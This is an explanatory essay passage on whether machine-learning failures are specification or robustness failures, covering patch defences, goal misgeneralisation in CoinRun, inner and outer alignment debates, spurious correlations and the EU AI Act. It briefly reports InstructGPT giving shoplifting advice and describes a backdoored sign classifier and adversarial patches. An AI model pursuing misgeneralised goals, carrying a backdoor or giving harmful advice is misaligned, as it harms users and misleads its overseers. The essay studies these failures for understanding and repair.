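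A system that only has to detect an attack, without recovering the right label, can do much better. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports certified accuracy within 0.5 to 5.8 percentage points of clean accuracy on three data sets, including ImageNet and German traffic signs, for patches covering 2% to 2.4% of the image.

Recovering the label is especially hard for traffic signs. Saxena and colleagues found that PatchCleanser with an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 could certify only 4.8% of them. The masks have to be larger than the patch, and one near the centre can hide the number on a speed limit sign, making 30, 50 and 80 look alike. They then trained the network on signs covered by pairs of the same masks, mostly near the centre. Certified accuracy rose to 60.0%, while accuracy on clean signs with the defence running fell from 96.1%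 to 93.7%. When they added real digital patches, designed against the network without its defence, accuracy was 85.7%, up from 74.6% before.

The new training rewards the network for naming the speed limit even when masks cover some or all of the number. If part of a digit is still visible, the network may have learned to recognize the digit from that part. When the whole number is covered, a correct answer has to come from a spurious feature, such as the surroundings of the sign. Saxena and colleagues don't separate these cases. Testing the network on signs with the number completely erased would separate them, because the digits couldn't contribute to any accuracy above guessing among the speed limits.

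## Ways to decide whether a failure is one of specification or robustness

Suppose a network trained on masked traffic signs has learned to guess the speed limit from the road around the sign. Two engineers could agree on every fact about its images, its loss and its mistakes, and still disagree about whether the failure is one of specification or robustness. To settle the disagreement, they need a rule for classifying failures as one or the other.

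Most of the work on such rules comes from AI alignment researchers, who are usually thinking of reinforcement learning. They call an objective *outer aligned* if it rewards what the designers want, and a trained system *inner aligned* if it pursues what the objective rewards. An outer alignment failure is roughly a specification failure. An inner alignment failure is narrower than a robustness failure, because it includes only cases where the system competently pursues the wrong goal. A robot that drives smoothly to the wrong room could be an example, but a robot that falls over just lacks robustness.

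### Two readings of a classifier's objective

Under the Gridworlds definition, the cow on the beach, like the dumbbell, can count as either kind of failure. It is a robustness failure if the objective is the rule for labelling any image, and a specification failure if the objective is the average loss over the images that the engineers collected.

The average loss can differ from what the designers want in two ways. Write $h^*$ for the rule they want. The loss may favour another rule:

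$$\hat{L}(h^*) > \min_h \hat{L}(h)$$

The rule $h^*$ may fail to minimise the objective, as with the cows and camels whose background was the more reliable cue. Or it may reach the minimum along with other rules, as it did when both cues were perfect. It seems natural to blame the objective when a wrong rule scores better than $h^*$, but less so when a wrong rule only ties with it, since every classifier's objective leaves some wrong rules unexcluded.

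Leike and colleagues also argue that training tends to correct robustness problems, because a more robust agent would usually collect more reward. The agent has no such incentive to correct a faulty reward function, so they suggest that safety research should give specification problems higher priority.

Checking whether more training would fix a classifier's failure doesn't settle which kind of failure it is, because the answer depends on the training data. More training on the same pictures of pastures and deserts won't teach a network that cows can stand on sand, which suggests a specification failure. But a few hundred correctly labelled pictures of cows on beaches would raise the loss and push the network towards the right answer, so the failure also looks like one of robustness. Once the classifier is in use, there is usually no loss to correct its errors, because nobody labels the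 pictures it receives.

### Comparing the objectives

The *objective test* compares the three levels of specification. If the ideal specification differs from the design specification, the failure is a specification failure. If those two match but the system does something else, it is a robustness failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022), a DeepMind paper, uses the same comparison to separate outer from inner misalignment.

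To apply this test, engineers have to know what label the design specification requires for pictures that weren't in the training set. This is easy for a cow on a beach, which any annotator would label "cow", but harder for noodles in a frying pan. If that picture had turned up in ImageNet's web search for "wok" and a careless checker had accepted it, its label would have been "wok". Whether the design specification was right therefore depends on which labelling process we imagine.

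Richard Ngo points out in *Outer vs inner misalignment* that such questions get harder as deployment conditions move further from training conditions, because there may be many reasonable ways to extend the original objective. For example, designers who agree on how to label a cow on a beach might disagree on how to label a statue of a cow.

Basing the answer on imagined labels also has a problem. Suppose two companies train the same network, from the same random seed, on the same pictures and labels. One company's labelling software has a bug that would label any cow on sand "camel", but the training pictures include no cows on sand. The two networks are therefore identical and make the same mistakes on beach pictures. Under the objective test, the first company has a specification failure and the other has a robustness failure, even though fixing the bug and retraining would give the first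 company the same network.

### Checking the feedback

The *feedback test* avoids this problem by considering only the feedback that the system received. The failure is one of specification if some of that feedback was bad, and one of robustness if all of it was good but the system still went wrong on new inputs. A classifier gets its feedback from the loss, which is computed from the labels.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed that good feedback can still produce the wrong rule. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level,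 even though the reward had been correct throughout. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for something its designers did not intend.

Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and also tried making the coin invisible, a check much like removing a cue from a picture. The agent's score barely changed, so it had apparently been hitting coins by accident on its way to the right.

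Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues is closer to image classification. They trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had learned to follow colour more than shape. Its training had not indicated whether colour or shape mattered. Langosco and colleagues say that engineers may need more varied training or a different inductive bias to specify the behaviour they want, which comes close to calling this a specification failure after all.

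Shah and colleagues extend the idea beyond reinforcement learning. They count a failure as goal misgeneralisation if the system could still do the intended task in the new setting, but its behaviour fits some other task instead. A system "could" do a task if it needs little further training to do it, compared with learning from scratch. The Waterbirds network qualifies, because retraining only its last layer repaired most of the failure. Alavi's network for cats and dogs does not, because the same retraining helped very little, so the network lacked the ability to do the intended task as well as fitting the wrong one.

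They also give examples from medicine, including a skin classifier that was more likely to call a picture malignant if it showed a ruler. Their suggestion that Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network can be understood as having learned to detect the hospital instead of the disease goes too far, because the network had learned something about pneumonia and used the hospital as well. A network that detected only which of two hospitals an X-ray came from would presumably have been close to guessing in Indiana, where this one had an AUC of 0.815. Langosco and colleagues are more cautious. They say that failures of ability and of aim are hard to separate in supervised learning, as in the dispute over whether adversarial examples are bugs or features.

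One practical difficulty with the feedback test is getting access to the feedback. OpenAI's language model InstructGPT gave detailed advice on shoplifting, although OpenAI had trained it to be harmless as well as helpful. If its training had mostly involved innocent questions, the model may have generalised badly from good feedback. If raters had preferred helpful answers even to harmful questions, the feedback was at fault. One of the model's creators guessed that the ratings had been inconsistent, and Shah and colleagues left the case undecided.

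Another difficulty is deciding how many wrong labels it takes to make a failure one of specification. Volkov and colleagues judged about 12% of ImageNet's validation labels to be wrong. If the training labels have a similar error rate and a single wrong label is enough, every failure of an ImageNet classifier is one of specification, including those unrelated to the wrong labels.

### The right answer for the right reason

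The feedback test also depends on what counts as good feedback. So far, good feedback has meant rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones. It could instead mean rewarding a right answer only when the network reaches it for the right reason.

Under this stricter standard, the label "cow" on a picture of a cow in a pasture can be bad feedback even though it is correct. A network can lower its loss by answering "cow" because of the grass rather than the animal. Every shortcut is then a specification failure, because a shortcut is by definition a rule that achieves a low loss by using cues that the designers don't want.

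The same label on the same picture would also be good feedback for one network and bad for another, depending on which cues each had used. An audit of the data could not detect the difference, so engineers would have to look inside the network or test it with edited pictures, and build the result into the loss. Shah and colleagues cite work on pictures of skin that attempted something similar by penalising a network's explanations of its answers.

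Ngo notes that if such methods succeed, more failures will count as failures of the feedback, because engineers could have penalised the internal activity that caused them. He regards this as an advantage, since a failure that engineers can trace to the feedback is easier to fix. But a failure could then move from one category to the other because somebody had invented a better tool, even if the network stayed the same.

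### Looking for the main cause

Ngo proposes classifying a failure by its main cause. A failure caused mainly by incorrect feedback in training is one of specification, while one caused mainly by the system's inductive bias corresponds to a robustness failure. To tell which was the main cause, he suggests measuring how much of the feedback engineers would have had to change to prevent the mistake. The main cause was the feedback if correcting a few training examples would have been enough, and the inductive bias if the system would have gone wrong despite large changes.

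The measure depends on which changes we allow. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, which suggests a problem with the training set-up. But this change added new situations and did not change the reward for reaching a coin. If we allow only changes to the rewards, there was nothing to correct. In a maze where the cheese was always near the top right corner, the agent kept using the location as a cue until the researchers spread the cheese over quite a large area, so the bias seems to have been stronger than in CoinRun.

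For classifiers, it makes sense to count the choice of training images as part of the feedback, because the loss is computed only on those images. Otherwise, engineers would have to attribute the effects of a badly skewed dataset to the network's inductive bias.

The more serious objection is that a failure may have no main cause. In Sagawa and colleagues' results on Waterbirds, the effect of each change to training depends on which change we consider first. Compared with ordinary training, replacing the average loss with group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 16.9 points, adding a large weight penalty lowered it by 38.7, and doing both raised it by 24.6. Group DRO therefore raised accuracy by 16.9 points without the penalty but by 63.3 with it, so no single number measures how much of the failure was due to the objective. The penalty's effect likewise changed from −38.7 points without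 group DRO to +7.7 with it.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes badly specified goals from badly generalised ones but accepts that one failure can involve both. That seems right for Waterbirds. It also means that the cause test often can't put mixed cases into one category, which was its purpose.

### Is a poor training distribution a faulty objective?

John Wentworth takes a firmer position in *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*, arguing that if training fully optimises the objective, any failure to carry over from training to use is a failure of the objective. He treats the training distribution as part of the objective, and counts an objective as good only if every system that does well on it in training also does well in use. On this view, when a trained system does badly in use, the objective rewarded the wrong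 thing if the system was the best available by that objective, and the optimisation was imperfect if it was not.

He gives the example of contraceptive pills. Natural selection shaped people in a world without the pills, where wanting them would not have affected how many descendants a person had. Today, the same desire reduces that number. On his account, the mismatch is between two objectives, reproductive success in the past environment and in the present one.

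The argument for a specification failure is convincing for cows and camels when the background predicts the label better than the animal's shape does, because a better optimiser would only rely on the background more efficiently. The argument also explains why an objective can be bad even when the labels are correct.

A commenter on the post objected that training conditions never exactly match those in use, so any mistake that first appears in use would be the fault of the objective, and the category would cover nearly everything. Wentworth replied that the conditions needn't be identical, as long as the whole training procedure can handle the differences that matter. But he later accepted in an update that it was reasonable to treat *generalisation error* separately. In the revised version, a system is aligned if its objective is right, what it learned carries over to use, and the optimisation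 is complete.

Another participant preferred to judge the objective by the behaviour it would reward with infinite data, and the trained system by whether it behaves well according to that objective. This test resembles the perfect learner described earlier, and it changes the conclusion about Waterbirds. Under Wentworth's original argument, the objective was at fault because the network had fitted its training pictures almost perfectly. With infinite data from the same source, though, the network could no longer memorise the exceptions, and a rule based on the bird would have the lowest loss, so the fault lies with what the network learned from 4,795 pictures.

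This proposal has to specify which distribution the infinite data comes from. A critic pointed out that if the data covers every possible situation, nobody can check whether an objective is good, and if it covers only the training distribution, the objective may look good while leaving out dangerous situations. For the cow on the beach, choosing between these distributions is the same as choosing between the two readings that made the Gridworlds definition ambiguous.

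### Six cases

The table applies the tests to six failures. It splits the objective test by the two readings of the objective, and the feedback test by the two standards for good feedback. In the last column, "specification" means the pictures, labels or loss were the main cause, and "robustness" would mean the network's inductive bias was.

| Failure | Objective: rule for any image | Objective: average over collected images | Feedback: right answer | Feedback: right answer for the right reason | Main cause |
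|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on a beach | Robustness | Specification | Robustness | Specification | Unclear |
| Hospital marker on an X-ray | Unclear | Specification | Unclear | Specification | Specification |
| Dumbbell with an arm | Robustness | Specification | Robustness | Specification | Unclear |
| Toaster patch | Robustness | Specification | Robustness | Unclear | Unclear |
| Written label on an object | Specification | Specification | Unclear | Specification | Specification |
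| Backdoor sticker with false labels | Specification | Specification | Specification | Specification | Specification |

The average-loss column has the same entry in every row, so that test can't distinguish between the cases. This illustrates the objection to Wentworth's original argument.

In the cow example, the other columns differ mostly in what they call the failure. Everyone accepts that the labels were correct and that grass was a useful cue in the training images. What mainly caused the failure is a factual question, and the answer depends on how well the cow's shape and the background each predict the label in that dataset.

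The dumbbell example fits the same pattern, but the evidence for it is weaker. Mordvintsev and colleagues didn't report testing the network on a dumbbell alone, so the failure listed in the table may not have happened.

With the hospital marker, the labels are in doubt because some of Mount Sinai's positive labels recorded only a possible pneumonia. If the designers wanted to detect pneumonia itself, some of those labels and the rule that produced them were probably wrong. But perfect labels would not have removed the cue if the hospitals still had very different rates of disease. The difference in rates is more clearly the main cause, because the performance gap between the training hospitals and Indiana nearly disappeared when Zech and colleagues made the rates equal.

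If only the labels matter, the toaster patch is a robustness failure, because no training image of a banana beside a patch was labeled "toaster". The stricter standard gives no clear answer, because we don't know whether the patch exaggerates a pattern that the loss rewarded or exploits a flaw in the network.

The written label differs from the toaster patch because CLIP's objective was to match pictures with captions, not to name the main object. Someone who posts a photograph of a clock next to a note saying "taxi" might well mention the word in the caption, so a perfect caption matcher could reasonably rank "taxi" above "clock". The objective suited CLIP's original task, and the mismatch appeared when people used it to classify objects. It is also unclear whether a caption that repeats the title on a book cover is bad feedback, because it is a good caption.

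By all the tests, the backdoor is a specification failure, although it involves an attacker and Leike and colleagues list adversaries under robustness. The adversary in one of their gridworlds hides the reward in whichever of two boxes the agent seems less likely to pick. This makes the reward harder to get but doesn't change what earns it. The supplier of a backdoored network does change what earns a low loss, by labelling stop signs that have yellow squares on them as speed-limit signs. The backdoor is also a failure only from the customer's point of view, since the supplier got the network it wanted.

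### Spurious for what purpose?

The stricter feedback standard requires somebody to judge which reasons are right. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2026) studied how researchers make that judgement. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that isn't causal. Only 12 of the 287 machine learning papers they sampled used this definition. Most justified calling a correlation spurious in one or more of four other ways, which Bell and Wang call *pragmatic frames*.

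The table gives their counts. The last column, which doesn't come from their study, illustrates each frame with an earlier example, the cancer networks that used microsatellite instability to predict BRAF mutations.

| Frame | Models should use correlations that... | Share of papers | Is microsatellite instability a spurious cue for BRAF? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisability | hold on new data | 44% | No, if the link holds at every hospital |
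| Relevance | are relevant to the task | 36% | Yes, if the task is to detect BRAF itself |
| Harmfulness | do no social or ethical harm | 28% | Yes, if it leads doctors to choose the wrong drug |
| Human-likeness | a person would use | 18% | Hard to say, since doctors rely on molecular tests |

The shares depend on how Bell and Wang read each paper, and the sample includes work on language as well as images. The shares are still good evidence that researchers use the word in different senses, often without saying which one they mean.

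Bell and Wang give an example from ImageNet that shows how much relevance depends on the task. A photograph in the class "tench", a kind of fish, shows a person holding up a catch. The person counts as irrelevant background, and therefore as spurious, because ImageNet has a class for the fish but none for an angler. Someone sorting holiday photographs might consider the person the main subject.

No correlation generalises to every possible distribution, so if a useful cue had to, every cue would be spurious. Researchers therefore have to choose which new conditions matter, but they rarely say which ones they have chosen. Whether a cue counts as spurious may depend on whether the new pictures come from another city or another continent.

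A failure sounds like one of robustness if the cue is bad because it stops working elsewhere, and like one of specification if the cue is bad because it isn't what the designers meant, even if it never stops working. A pasture can be a bad cue for cows for both reasons. Two researchers who classify this failure differently may therefore agree about what the network did but object to the cue for different reasons.

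### Which repair to try

The first repair for the cow on the beach is the same whether the failure is one of specification or robustness. Wentworth blames the training distribution, so his view would lead engineers to collect more varied pictures. Shah and colleagues treat spurious correlations as a kind of robustness failure, and the first remedy they discuss is also more varied training data. They add that engineers would have to anticipate every relevant kind of variety, and that spurious cues show that people often miss some even in image classification.

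There is a good case for not sorting most failures. Some are clear, such as the boat race, where the reward was wrong, and CoinRun, where it was right. Many others are mixtures, and arguing over their category can distract engineers from more useful facts, such as whether the labels are wrong, whether the rule the designers want has the lowest loss, and whether the network already extracts the core feature. For example, a network with correct labels and good features may need only a new last layer, while a backdoored one needs its false labels removed.

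Engineers can still use the two ideas to plan their work. They can first decide what counts as good feedback and build a labelling process that provides it. They can then look for pictures the trained network gets wrong, and either add those pictures to the training set or change the network's inductive bias. They can do all this without deciding afterwards which step each failure belongs to.

*Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* objects to the division more fundamentally. It argues that it is a mistake to regard a reward or loss only as a statement of what the designers want, and compares the loss to a chisel that shapes the network. On this view, engineers should ask how a labelled picture changes the network rather than whether the label expresses the right wish. For example, labelling a picture of a cow in a pasture "cow" may strengthen the network's response to grass,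 to horns or to both. This view fits the evidence on inductive bias well, but designers still have to say what they want, because otherwise nobody could tell a good result from a bad one.

The category matters more for an attack. Someone who sees the toaster patch as a data problem might collect more pictures of toasters and bananas. Someone who sees it as a robustness problem might use a masking defence such as PatchCleanser, whose guarantee holds whatever pattern the patch exploits. Masking can't fix a shortcut such as the pasture, which is too large to fit under a mask.

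### Who is responsible

Engineers can also use the two categories to divide responsibility. *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* argues that the division is unclear for systems with a narrow task because nobody has said which problems the objective should prevent and which the training process should. It proposes deciding this in advance. For example, one team might be responsible for collecting at least 500 pictures of each animal on each background, and another for reaching 90% accuracy on every group with that many pictures. If the classifier then failed on cows on sand, the teams could tell which of them was at fault without agreeing on a theory of specification.

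The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, similarly divides the duties for systems it classes as high-risk between separate articles. Article 10 requires the images used for training and testing to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. They must also reflect the particular setting in which people will use the system. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including resistance to errors and deliberate attacks.

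A pneumonia detector would often be high-risk under the Act as adopted, because it is a medical device that needs outside approval. If it relied on hospital markers, investigators could ask under Article 10 whether its X-rays represented the hospitals that would use it, and under Article 15 whether it was accurate enough there. A phone app that recognises cows would normally fall outside both articles. A car's sign recognition would also not fall directly under them, because the Act leaves cars mainly to separate vehicle-approval rules.

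Under the Act as adopted, both articles would apply from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses it lists, such as certain systems for hiring or border control, and from 2 August 2027 to products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Companies should check the current version of the Act for the date that applies to their product.

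Article 15 of the Act requires providers to guard, where appropriate, against manipulation of training data and against inputs designed to make a system go wrong. The Act therefore treats a backdoor as a cybersecurity problem, although every test in the table classes it as a specification failure. This makes little difference to who is responsible, because the duties in both articles fall on the provider, usually the company that puts the system on the market under its own name. A provider that bought a backdoored network from a dishonest supplier would still have to show that it had taken suitable precautions.
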